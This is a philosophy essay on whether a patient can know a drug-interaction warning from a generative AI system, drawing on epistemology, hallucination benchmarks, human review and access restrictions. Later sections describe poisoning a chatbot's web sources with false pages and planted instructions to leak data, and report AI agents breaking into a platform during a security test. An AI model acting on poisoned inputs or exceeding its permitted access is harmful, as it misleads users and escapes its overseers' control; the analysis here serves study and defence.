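Shortcuts could affect Marta even if nobody tampered with the system. It might warn her only because questions about taking a statin with an antibiotic usually lead to a warning in the text it learned from. One could test for this by asking about simvastatin and an antibiotic that does not slow simvastatin's breakdown. If the system gave the same warning, its answer about clarithromycin would be right for the wrong reason. Marta would not think to run this test, and would not know which antibiotic to ask about.

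### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a language model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Their central idea is that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. They consider a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and show that

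(share of the model's statements that are errors) ≳ 2 × (share of test statements it misclassifies).

In full, the bound is

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the share of errors in what the model produces, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is how often it misclassifies statements in the "is it valid?" test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The last two terms are small when erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones and the model is well calibrated. Birthdays meet the first condition, since each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones.

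No pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model can learn the date only from text that mentions it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will answer at least about a fifth of questions about birthdays falsely, even if the text contains no errors. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

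Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". But most tests of AI models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only raise the score, so developers who select models by these scores end up favouring models that guess. When Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

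In a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) recommend penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

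### How often are the answers false?

The *Nature* paper also tested four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Many are obscure, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. The researchers then added a consistency check. Each model answered the question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The paper's scores with and without a penalty for errors allow one to work out how often each model was wrong. In this table the first figure in each cell is for the plain model and the second is for the model with the check, all in per cent:

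| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 72 → 87 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 53 → 75 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 51 → 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 55 → 63 |

The last column matters most to a user who believes whatever she reads, because it gives the share of her resulting beliefs that would be true.

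Newer models do better. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, scores models from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a best score of 13 when the test came out in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, at 67 per cent. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 still gave false answers to about 24 per cent of the questions.

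Another test, HalluHard, comes closer to ordinary use. Its designers wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second AI model added two follow-up questions to each. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best result of any model tested, hallucinating in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent without web search.

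Error rates are much lower on some narrower tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models invent the names of software packages, using about 40,000 outputs from each of five models. Between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59 per cent in an earlier study, so the best result had not improved.

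None of these figures applies directly to Marta. Tests such as SimpleQA use questions that few people would ask, so they probably overstate how often everyday answers are wrong. But the figures show that a single model's reliability can vary greatly with the kind of question, which makes it difficult to defend a general claim that AI answers are reliable or that they are unreliable.

### Does a low error rate make error remote?

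Language models usually generate their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The claim that an answer could easily have been different can therefore be taken fairly literally. If Marta had asked a minute later, she could have received a different answer.

The consistency check roughly measures this kind of fragility. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell from 71 to 61 per cent of the questions, and Grok 4's from 49 to 36. Some of this loss may come from misjudging whether two answers agreed, but much of it probably consists of true answers that the model would not have repeated, which fit Pritchard's description well. However, most of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers passed the check, and they are not fragile just because others are.

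Consistency does not guarantee truth either. Between 9 and 20 per cent of the questions still received a wrong answer after the check, in most cases presumably because the model had made the same mistake twice. The wording of a question can also affect accuracy. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models, mostly older open ones, about concepts that do not exist. They answered wrongly 16.2 per cent of the time when asked directly whether such a concept existed, and 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what it meant. A user who has heard of a non-existent drug interaction might therefore get a sound answer if she asks whether it is real, but an invented explanation if she asks how it works.

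Pritchard measures closeness by how little would have to change for the answer to be false. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility may be close when its probability, given the system's output, is above some threshold. On that view, developers could eventually make answers safe just by reducing errors far enough. One problem is that a lottery ticket's one-in-a-million chance of winning would presumably fall below any reasonable threshold, so the ticket holder would know that she had lost. In *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, Vandenburgh accepts that ordinary safety cannot explain every case of statistical evidence and proposes a causal safety condition instead.

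### The system, the topic or the single answer

Marta's case raises another difficulty. The chemistry behind her drugs' interaction could not easily have been different, so her belief that she should not take them together is true in every close possibility. The belief would be just as safe if she had reached it by tossing a coin. Beliefs about arithmetic raise the same problem.

Safety theorists can reply as they do about Henry, by also counting other beliefs that Marta could easily have formed. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have believed that the drugs were harmless together. But the theorists then have to say which other beliefs count. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* tests the existing proposals on one case of lucky true belief and one case of knowledge, and argues that all of them get both cases wrong.

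Pritchard's conclusion is about generative AI as a source, which suggests that all its answers count when judging how closely it is tied to the truth. That seems too strict, because a historian who invents the birthdays of film stars can still teach people about Napoleon, as long as the habit doesn't carry over to what they say about him. Counting only answers to Marta's exact question may be too lenient, since she would have believed the system just as readily about other drugs.

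The work on pretraining suggests something in between. Reliability seems to depend on how well the training text covers a fact, and doctors have long known about the interaction between simvastatin and clarithromycin. The training text probably mentions it many times, so the system's warning is likely to be stable. A question about two rarely prescribed drugs would be more like a question about an obscure person's birthday. Marta cannot tell the two kinds of question apart, but that alone does not rule out knowledge. Henry cannot tell barns from facades, yet in an ordinary county he still knows that he is looking at a barn. For a safety theorist, whether Marta knows depends on whether she could easily have asked about a poorly documented pair. She could have if her doctor almost prescribed a rare antibiotic instead, but not if doctors nearly always choose from a few well-studied drugs.

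### Are current models still indifferent to truth?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) hold a stronger version of Pritchard's third premise. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they describe text generation as a random walk through learned patterns of words. The same process produces true and false statements, and in their view nothing inside the model separates the two. They think connecting a model to documents or search tools makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing".

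The claim that nothing inside the model separates true statements from false ones is hard to reconcile with other findings. Kalai and his colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's internal activity contains signals of whether its answer is likely to be correct. Training can also change whether a model guesses or declines when it lacks an answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining on questions they failed to answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer in 98 per cent of these cases, while the small versions of its successor GPT-5 did so in only 3 to 4 per cent. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that its family of Arabic-centred models also usually abstains, whereas two of the three frontier models in the same comparison mostly guessed. Guessing is therefore common in current generative AI, but it does not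 seem unavoidable.

"Indifferent to truth" is also a slightly inaccurate description of how developers train these models. A test that awards a point for each correct answer rewards truth, but it scores a false answer no lower than an abstention. A model trained towards such tests is more like a student who guesses in an exam, hoping to be right, than someone who does not care about the truth. But a lucky guess is not knowledge either, so Pritchard could give up the premise of indifference and argue from guessing alone.

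A model that abstains often helps Marta only if it abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. In *PhantomBench*, the models that most often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more often when the concepts were real. On AA-Omniscience, MiniCPM5-1B is the model least likely to give a false answer when it fails to give a correct one, but it is very small and not among the leaders for accuracy. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that an unreleased Google model combines a low hallucination rate with reasonable accuracy, but the report comes from a minor news site and needs confirmation. In the *Nature* experiment, the researchers told four models that abstaining would earn 75 or 90 per cent of the credit for a correct answer. All four still answered so many questions wrongly that they would have scored higher by never answering.

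Web search helps with some errors more than others. On HalluHard's research questions, search reduced the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 cited nonexistent sources from 38.6 to 7 per cent. The rate at which its sources failed to support its claims fell from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent, but this remained a much more common problem. A link to a genuine drug leaflet would probably reassure Marta, even if the leaflet did not mention the interaction.

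These results weaken Pritchard's third premise but do not refute it. They suggest that a model's answers become less fragile when it can draw on a well-documented fact and has learned to abstain when it cannot. They also show that several of the best models of late 2025 were far from meeting the second condition.

### The reliabilist reply

A reliabilist can object that Pritchard and Vandenburgh ask for too much. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that people may trust a computer system's outputs if the system is reliable in the setting where they use it. On this view, a shortcut is a defect only if it leads to more errors in practice. If a system were right about drug interactions 99.9 per cent of the time, it would be odd to deny that its users learn from it, since people learn from human experts who also make mistakes.

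This reply need not rely on a percentage alone. Pritchard mentions Orestis Palermos, who argues that reliability can guarantee safety if it means more than a high success rate, though Pritchard is sceptical. Bogardus offers a counterexample to the claim that knowledge must be safe. At the UC Irvine conference, Ted Mark proposed that a language model can reliably report what an expert would say. A user may then believe the answer if the expert is an authority on the subject and the user has good reason to think the model reports such experts reliably. Marta's warning could meet the first condition, since pharmacologists give it, but she would still need good reason to think the model reports them reliably.

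The most serious problem for the reply is that a program can have a high success rate without detecting the cases that matter. Vandenburgh points out that if 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever detects it will be right about 98 per cent of the time, regardless of whether its outputs are connected to the disease. Similarly, if 98 per cent of the drug pairs people asked about were harmless, a program that called every pair harmless would be right 98 per cent of the time. A user who asked about a harmless pair would gain a true belief from a reliable process, yet the program would have given her the same answer about a dangerous one. A reliabilist can respond that the process should be described more narrowly, so that the program's failures on dangerous pairs count against it, but this brings back the problem of how to choose the description.

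Even on the reliabilist view, whether Marta knows depends on how often the system is right about questions like hers, which general tests do not measure. A model that gives true answers to 72 per cent of the obscure questions it attempts might give true answers to nearly all questions about common drugs. If it does, a reliabilist can say that she already knows, without any oversight of the answers. But Durán and Formanek warn that systems are often less accurate in use than on prepared tests, so somebody would have to measure how well the system answers the questions that people like Marta ask.

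## Can someone else's checking make the user's belief knowledge?

Suppose the company behind Marta's AI system hires pharmacists to read its answers about drugs and withhold the false ones. A pharmacist reads the warning about simvastatin and clarithromycin, finds it correct and releases it. Marta then reads the same warning she would have read without the review, so if the review has brought her closer to knowledge, it did so through the work of a pharmacist she has never met.

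Pritchard denies that people can gain knowledge just by trusting generative AI, but two of his examples suggest how a second mechanism could help. He does not apply either to AI oversight. In one, a client knows that her tax adviser is slapdash, but also that his boss regularly audits his work. She does not trust him, yet she has good reason to rely on him. In the other, skydivers carry a reserve parachute even though the main one rarely fails, because two parachutes could not easily both fail.

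Marta's case is more like the skydiver's than the client's. The client can reasonably rely on her adviser because she knows about the audits, whereas Marta may not know that anyone reviews her answers. A reserve parachute that opens automatically protects even a skydiver who has forgotten she is wearing it. Similarly, whether or not Marta knows about the review, a false answer would have to get past both the system and the pharmacist before she could believe it.

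*On the possibility of knowledge through unsafe testimony* (Madison, 2020) examines a case of testimony from Sanford Goldberg that has much the same structure. Frank pours away his leftover milk every morning but keeps the empty carton in the fridge until noon. His visiting sister, Mary, sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. She is right, but only because Frank forgot to pour it away today, so she could easily have been wrong. However, Frank is in the room and would have corrected her at once if he had emptied the carton. Goldberg concludes that Sonny's belief is safe even though Mary's statement was not.

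Lackey objects that Sonny forms his belief before Frank can step in, so the belief is unsafe at that moment. If it becomes safe a few seconds later, it no longer rests only on what Mary said. Madison agrees, and concludes that nobody can get a safe belief solely from unsafe testimony. He adds that Frank's presence, and what Frank would have done if Mary had been wrong, support Sonny's belief even though Frank does nothing.

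Marta's pharmacist avoids the problem of timing because she reads the answer before Marta does. When an answer is true, she lets it through, so her contribution, like Frank's, is what she would have done with a false one. Madison's conclusion affects only how to classify Marta's belief. That belief rests partly on the system's answer and partly on the pharmacist, so it is not purely testimonial, but people often know things on more than one basis.

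### The broken thermometer

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, gives a reason to doubt that safety is enough for knowledge. A man called Temp checks the temperature of a room on a broken thermometer whose readings vary at random. But a hidden helper controls the heating, and each time Temp looks, the helper makes the room match the reading. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true and could not easily have been false. Yet it seems clear that he does not know the temperature. Pritchard says that Temp's beliefs have the wrong direction of fit with the facts, because the helper changes the temperature to match the reading when Temp's beliefs ought to follow the temperature.

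Like the helper, a reviewer works out of sight and makes it likely that someone else's beliefs are true. But the helper changes the facts to match the reading, while the reviewer only controls which answers get through. A pharmacist can't change how the liver breaks down simvastatin, but a competent one would withhold the warning if the two drugs were harmless together, so what Marta reads depends on what the drugs do.

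Suppose we change Temp's case slightly. The helper cannot touch the heating, but he has an accurate thermometer of his own and blanks out the broken one whenever it is wrong, so Temp sees only correct readings. Together, the helper and the broken thermometer work like a slow but accurate thermometer, and it seems Temp could learn the temperature from it. If he can, review can supply the right fit even when the original source produces its answers at random.

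But this requires an almost perfect reviewer. Suppose the broken thermometer is right one time in ten, and the helper blanks out 80 per cent of the wrong readings and 5 per cent of the right ones. About 65 per cent of the readings Temp sees would still be wrong. An ordinary reviewer can make the answers users see reliably true only if the system is already fairly accurate.

Pritchard's other explanation of Temp's ignorance is more of a problem for Marta. He says Temp's success is due entirely to something outside Temp, and not at all to Temp's abilities. Pritchard therefore proposes that a person knows P if and only if her true belief that P is safe and is the product of her relevant cognitive abilities, so that her safe success is to a significant degree creditable to her.

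Broncano-Berrocal (2014) argues in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology* that this ability condition does not guarantee the right direction of fit, although Pritchard added it for that purpose. If that is correct, the two explanations of Temp's ignorance are separate. Marta's belief has the right direction of fit, but her own abilities may have contributed too little for it to be knowledge.

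### Who deserves the credit?

The idea that knowledge involves credit comes partly from Greco (2004), who holds in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* that when we attribute knowledge to people, we mean to give them credit for getting things right. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, rejects this view because of cases like the following. Morris has just arrived at Chicago's railway station and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. She has lived in the city all her life and correctly tells him that it is two blocks east. Lackey thinks Morris clearly knows where the tower is, but that the credit belongs to the passer-by, because her familiarity with Chicago explains why his belief is true.

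Morris does contribute something, since he would not have believed a drunk or anyone who told him that the tower was in France. But this does not explain why he is right about its location. Similarly, Marta chose a system, asked a clear question, understood the reply and would have rejected an absurd one, but none of this explains why she is right about these two drugs.

Wayne Riggs, who defends the credit view, denies that Morris knows, and calls accepting a random stranger's word "terrible epistemic practice". John Greco, another defender, says that Morris earns credit if he can reliably tell good sources from bad ones. Lackey replies that a convincing liar looks just like an honest resident, and that if knowledge required the ability to tell them apart, we could not learn a fellow passenger's name or occupation by asking.

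Greco and Riggs also suggest that the speaker and the hearer can share the credit for the hearer's true belief. Lackey objects by comparing Morris with a driver who, like Henry, sees a real barn among facades. The driver's eyesight explains much more of her true belief than Morris's choice of passer-by explains of his. If Morris's small contribution earns him enough credit for knowledge, the driver's should too, but most defenders of the credit view deny that she knows.

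Pritchard's two-part definition avoids this difficulty. The safety condition rules out knowledge for the driver, so the ability condition can be lenient enough to allow it for Morris. Pritchard gives a visitor like Morris some credit because she would have become cautious if her informant had been vague, shifty or hostile. Marta would get less warning, since a fluent false answer shows none of these signs. It is unclear whether her contribution is "significant", and the definition gives no way to measure it.

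Other versions of the credit view require less of Marta. In *Two problems of easy credit*, Riggs (2008) distinguishes credit as praise from credit as attributability, so a person need not deserve praise for what she knows. Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, argues that testimonial knowledge requires a basic achievement somewhere in the chain of speakers, but not necessarily by the hearer. The pharmacologists' discovery of the interaction between Marta's drugs would meet this requirement. If an AI system produced a result that no human had worked out, a reviewer who verified it might provide the missing achievement.

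*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes two further views that bear on a reviewer's role. Ernest Sosa calls a performance "fully apt" when the performer's competence at assessing the risk of failure guides their competence at the task to success. Review is somewhat similar, since the pharmacist assesses the risk that the system's answer is false. But Sosa's account concerns one performer, whereas here a machine produces the answer, a pharmacist assesses it and Marta believes it. Linda Zagzebski holds that knowledge must come from intellectual virtues, which include a desire for contact with reality. According to the paper, her view implies that a loop in which one program generates answers and another checks them cannot produce knowledge, however reliable it is. Both a human reviewer and Marta can have the desire that such a loop lacks.

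The objection from credit is too strong if it implies that Marta lacks knowledge just because other people did most of the work. By that standard, Morris and the man who reads the lottery result in a newspaper would lack knowledge too. Newspaper readers never see the checking that keeps the printed numbers correct and could not do it themselves, yet they still seem to learn the result. If they do, a pharmacist's unseen checking should be able to help Marta know about her drugs.

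Pritchard's account of why people have a concept of knowledge supports this conclusion. Following Edward Craig, he imagines a society that introduces the concept to pick out good informants. He points out that "reliable informant" can mean someone with a reliable ability or someone others can rely on, and that it can be appropriate to rely on an informant whose ability is unreliable. An AI system with a good reviewer might be a source of this kind.

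### A thousand answers

How much review helps depends on what reviewers catch. In an invented example, an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers read every answer and stop 80 of the false ones and, by mistake, 45 of the true ones. 100 of the questions are hard, and the system does much worse on these.

| Questions | Answers given | False answers | False answers stopped | True answers stopped | Answers released | False answers released |
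|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 60 | 56 | 42 | 802 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hard | 100 | 40 | 24 | 3 | 73 | 16 (22%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |

Review reduces the overall share of false answers from 10 to 2.3 per cent, but the risk that remains depends heavily on how hard the question is. A user who asks an easy question and gets an answer has a 1 in 200 chance of reading something false. For a hard question, the chance is more than 1 in 5, even though reviewers have approved the answer.

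The calculation can be put in general terms. Let *f* be the share of the system's answers that are false and *v* the share that reviewers read. Of the answers they read, they stop a share *c* of the false ones and a share *w* of the true ones. The share of released answers that are false is then

*f*(1 − *vc*) / [*f*(1 − *vc*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *vw*)].

Iizuka's formula for a vigilant hearer is the special case in which the reviewer reads every answer and judges true and false answers equally well. A reviewer with the right training can judge answers more accurately than Marta can, however vigilant she is.

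When reviewers stop the 45 true answers, users lose what they would have learned from them. Ólafsson discusses the same loss in groups that practise gatekeeping, where members check outsiders' claims strictly but accept one another's more readily. This saves effort, but a false claim that one member accepts can spread through the whole group, and a true claim that a member wrongly rejects may never reach the others. More careful checking reduces both problems, but Ólafsson argues that a group could eliminate them only by checking everything as strictly as it would without gatekeeping, which would save no effort.

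Reviewers can also reduce errors by withholding more answers. If they withheld 95 of the 100 false answers but also 300 of the 900 true ones, about 0.8 per cent of the released answers would be false, but a third of the true answers would never reach the people who asked for them.

### What each account says about Marta

Suppose Marta's question is one of the easy ones. On an internalist view, the review makes no difference to her justification unless she has learned about it. A reliabilist will say that her position has improved, because 99.5 per cent of released answers to easy questions are true, compared with about 93 per cent before review. This holds even if only processes inside her own head count, because the review improves her environment by making more of the answers she reads true. As before, the figure depends on how the process is described. If it is described as "believing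 a released answer", the figure is 97.7 per cent.

The sensitivity condition concerns whether the pharmacist would have stopped this particular warning if the two drugs had been harmless together and the system had warned Marta anyway. The pharmacist would have stopped it if she checks every warning against an accurate list of interactions. In that case, Marta would not have believed by the same method that the drugs were dangerous together, so her actual belief is sensitive.

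For a safety theorist, whether Marta's belief is safe depends on why the reviewers miss the four false answers to easy questions. They may miss them because they get tired late in the day. If Marta's answer could easily have arrived then, a false answer could easily have reached her, even if the average error rate is low. But the same error rate could also arise because all four answers concern drugs missing from the pharmacists' list. If that is the reason, and both of Marta's drugs are on the list, error is a remote possibility for her and her belief is safe.

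Ability-based accounts of knowledge differ on whether Marta knows. On Pritchard's two-part definition, she knows if her belief is safe and her own contribution is significant. If knowledge requires that the credit be mainly hers, she does not know, but by the same standard neither does Morris.

If her question is hard, most of these accounts no longer count her belief as knowledge. Few reliabilists would accept a process that is wrong 22 per cent of the time on such questions as a source of knowledge about them, even if it is wrong only 2.3 per cent of the time overall. She could also easily have received a false answer, unless her question was an exception among the hard ones.

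### Review must aim at truth

So far the reviewers have been looking for false answers, but many companies and governments are more concerned with harmful ones. Instructions for making a poison may be accurate, while a wrong date for a medieval battle is unlikely to hurt anyone. Suppose that 10 of the 100 false answers in the example are dangerous, and that a screen for harm stops only those 10. Then 90 of the 990 answers released, or 9.1 per cent, would still be false.

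A medical reviewer who screens answers for harm may catch false assurances but miss false warnings. A false assurance that two drugs are safe together could injure someone, so she has a reason to check it. A false warning usually seems harmless, so she may let it pass. The release of an assurance would then depend heavily on whether it was true, but the release of a warning would not. Marta received a warning, and if a fault had made the system warn everyone about every pair of drugs, such a reviewer might have approved all the warnings.

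The human oversight that European law requires is mainly meant to limit harm. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the stated aim of preventing or minimising "risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. These abilities would also help someone check whether an answer is true, but Article 14 does not generally require anyone to check each answer.

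For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, the EU AI Act does require people to check whether individual outputs are true. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A general chatbot that answers Marta's question may not count as high-risk, and the duties for systems that do have been delayed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

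Even a reviewer who wants to stop falsehoods may end up screening for something else. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that AI tools for detecting misinformation mostly pick up its generic qualities. They can therefore pass a false claim that lacks those qualities and block a true one that has them. Likewise, a tool that flagged drug advice for an alarming tone might block Marta's true warning and release a calm, false assurance.

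### Review must cover the answer in question

Reading every answer takes a lot of work, so an overseer may read only a sample. If reviewers read 5 per cent of the answers in the example, with the same success as before, about 9.7 per cent of the released answers would be false, which is barely better than with no review. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* similarly argues that computer scientists can feasibly test only a very small sample of an algorithm's decisions, and that their tests may not improve its other decisions.

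Spot checks are still useful for measuring reliability. If reviewers pick 50 of 1,000 answers at random and find 5 false ones, they have some evidence that about a tenth of all the answers are false. But the check doesn't keep the false answers among the other 950 from reaching users.

If Marta's answer was one of the 50 that a pharmacist checked, one might argue that her belief is safe, even though she could easily have received an unchecked answer. The argument would rest on an analogy with Madison's example of a father who sees that his daughter is healthy. He could easily have phoned his wife instead, and she would have said that the girl was well even if she were ill, to spare him worry. His belief is still safe, because he formed it by looking.

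But the father would have used a different method if he had phoned. Marta reads the answer and believes it whether or not a pharmacist has checked it. If that is her method, the unchecked answers she could easily have received count against her having knowledge, just as the facades count against Henry's having it. A safety theorist could avoid this result by treating the pharmacist's check as part of the method, but would need a principled reason to do so. The case for knowledge would be stronger if a label marked the checked answers and Marta believed only those.

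A later audit has a different weakness, because when Marta reads her answer, the auditor has not yet done anything to rule out a false one. This is a clearer form of Lackey's objection to Goldberg. If the auditor later finds a mistake, the company can warn her. If he confirms the answer and someone tells her, she gains a new basis for her belief. But if nobody tells her anything, the audit does not change how well her belief is tied to the facts.

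Earlier audits can still help her indirectly, because they may have led developers to correct faults or to stop the system from answering questions about drugs it handles badly. Pritchard's tax adviser example is ambiguous about when the boss checks the returns. If he checks each return before it goes to the tax office, the client benefits from review of her own return. If he checks only afterwards, she depends on how earlier audits have affected the adviser's work.

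### The reviewer's errors must be independent of the system's

A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the system it checks gives little protection. Suppose a second AI system, used as a reviewer, is right on 90 per cent of the 1,000 questions. If its errors were unrelated to the first system's, it would disagree with at least 90 of the 100 false answers, on average. But if it gave the same false answers to the same 100 questions, it would disagree with none of them. Its accuracy is 90 per cent in both cases, so we cannot work out from a reviewer's accuracy alone how many of the system's errors it will catch.

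Two AI systems that learned from similar text may well share some errors. Using one to review the other can solve the coverage problem, because software can read every answer, but the review may not be independent. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes a related danger in AI agents. A claim that passes through a software tool can gain the status of knowledge even though nothing connects its justification to the fact that would make it true. The paper calls this an architectural form of the Gettier problem. For example, a developer might label an answer "verified" after asking the same model whether it was correct.

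Human reviewers can lose their independence too. Lange considers a doctor who replaces her own medical reasoning with an AI system's diagnosis, without understanding how the system reached it. If she were reviewing the system, her approval would only repeat its diagnosis. Lange also worries that experts may lose their skills by deferring too much, and that AI systems do not show the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal a human expert's mistakes. He argues for meaningful human oversight partly because of these concerns, since people who keep weighing their own reasons are more likely to notice when a system is wrong.

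An independent check requires another way of finding out the truth. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circle that developers face when they design AI to resist misinformation. They must know that the selection process is reliable to know that a flagged claim is misinformation, but to know that the process is reliable, they must already know that the claims it flags are misinformation. Marta's pharmacist can avoid this circle because clinical and laboratory studies provide evidence about the two drugs that does not come from the AI system.

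The problem is harder to avoid on disputed questions. Developers could use expert consensus as the standard, but the paper points out that consensus changes and that experts sometimes agree for practical reasons. Lasting agreement is also most likely on questions that are easy to answer. This is a serious limitation because AI systems tend to do well on well-documented questions anyway, so a reviewer may have the best independent evidence on the questions where users least need her help.

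The paper proposes relying instead on many "knowledge intermediaries", people who pass information from experts to the public and can challenge one another. AI would be one more intermediary, with no special authority over the rest. Ólafsson's conditions for justified gatekeeping are similar. A gatekeeping group should belong to a community of connected groups, have enough autonomy in forming its beliefs, and be rational by its own standards. These conditions are meant to make gatekeeping errors less serious, not less frequent.

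Disagreement between pharmacists, doctors and drug regulators could expose a reviewer who keeps approving the same false answer, but often only after some users had believed it. For those users, the disagreement would work like a later audit. Marta would benefit only if it had corrected the reviewer before she asked her question.

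## Does restricting access to an AI system make its answers more trustworthy?

A reviewer deals with an answer after the system produces it. A company can also restrict access beforehand by limiting who may use the system, what they may use it for, what the system can reach, or who can alter the material it works from. Some of these limits change the chance that Marta's answer is false, while others change only how much harm the system could do.

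The table applies each kind of restriction to an imaginary system that answers questions about drugs.

| Restriction | Example | Chance that an answer is false | Harm it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Only pharmacists can open an account | The same for any given question | Misuse by other people |
| What they may use it for | The system answers only questions about common drugs | The same for each question it still answers, but lower on average if it did worse on the rest | Injury from bad advice about rare drugs |
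| What it can reach | The system cannot search the web or send messages | Lower if the web contains falsehoods, higher if the system lacks a fact that the web would supply | Leaked records and unwanted orders |
| Who can alter its inputs | The system reads only leaflets that the drug regulator's staff can edit | Lower if someone would otherwise plant falsehoods | Planted instructions to leak or delete data |

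Restricting who can use an AI system does the least to make its answers true. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Mythos mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. If a verified laboratory and an ordinary Fable user both asked about simvastatin, the answers they received would presumably be equally likely to be true. A system reserved for pharmacists might lead to fewer false beliefs, because pharmacists ask clearer questions and notice bad answers. But that benefit would come from their training, and Marta, who has no account, would get no answer.

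Limits on what an AI system can access often have nothing to do with its answers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The pause could prevent another break-in, but OpenAI did not intend it to make the models more accurate.

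### Keeping adversaries away from the inputs

Vandenburgh gives the best argument that restricting access can protect knowledge, holding that deception undermines knowledge only where it is likely enough. Researchers have changed the label a classifier gives an image by altering a single pixel. One response is to make the model robust to such attacks, but Vandenburgh argues that knowledge does not require this.

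Where attacks are likely, even a true answer from a genuine input is unsafe, because the user could easily have received the same answer from an altered input. A developer can prevent this by making the model robust to attacks or by keeping adversaries away from its inputs. If adversaries cannot reach the inputs, manipulation could not easily happen, so a model they could in principle fool can still give people knowledge.

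Vandenburgh describes a model that diagnoses Covid from a chest X-ray. In one situation the patient has Covid. In another she does not, but someone has hacked the hospital's records and made her X-ray look exactly like the one in the first. The model receives identical data in both, yet Vandenburgh considers the two situations very far apart, because many facts would have to change to turn one into the other. This seems right for a hospital with good security and no determined enemies. But if a gang were altering X-rays every week through an unprotected records system, very little would have to change. The distance between the two situations therefore depends partly on the hospital's security.

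The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. Suppose a campaign against drug warnings has published forty pages saying that simvastatin is safe with every antibiotic, and only ten honest pages cover the subject. The chatbot happens to open an honest page and correctly warns Marta. She is in much the same position as Henry among the barn facades, because the chatbot could easily have opened a false page and she would have believed it just as readily.

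Now suppose the company lets the system read only the drug regulator's leaflets. The forty false pages are still on the web, but they cannot affect the answer Marta gets. To mislead her, the campaigners would have to get a false statement into the leaflets. Her belief can now be safe, even if the model would repeat any planted falsehood it read. If nobody had published false pages, she would not have needed this protection.

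A filter that removes suspicious pages gives weaker protection than a short list of permitted sources. Suppose attackers publish new pages every day and the filter catches 99 in 100. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is close only if it is probable enough, which might make Marta's belief safe. Pritchard would probably compare the filter to his faulty parachute, which usually opens but comes close to failing on every jump. If a false page would have got through with slightly different wording, Marta was close to error even on days when the filter worked.

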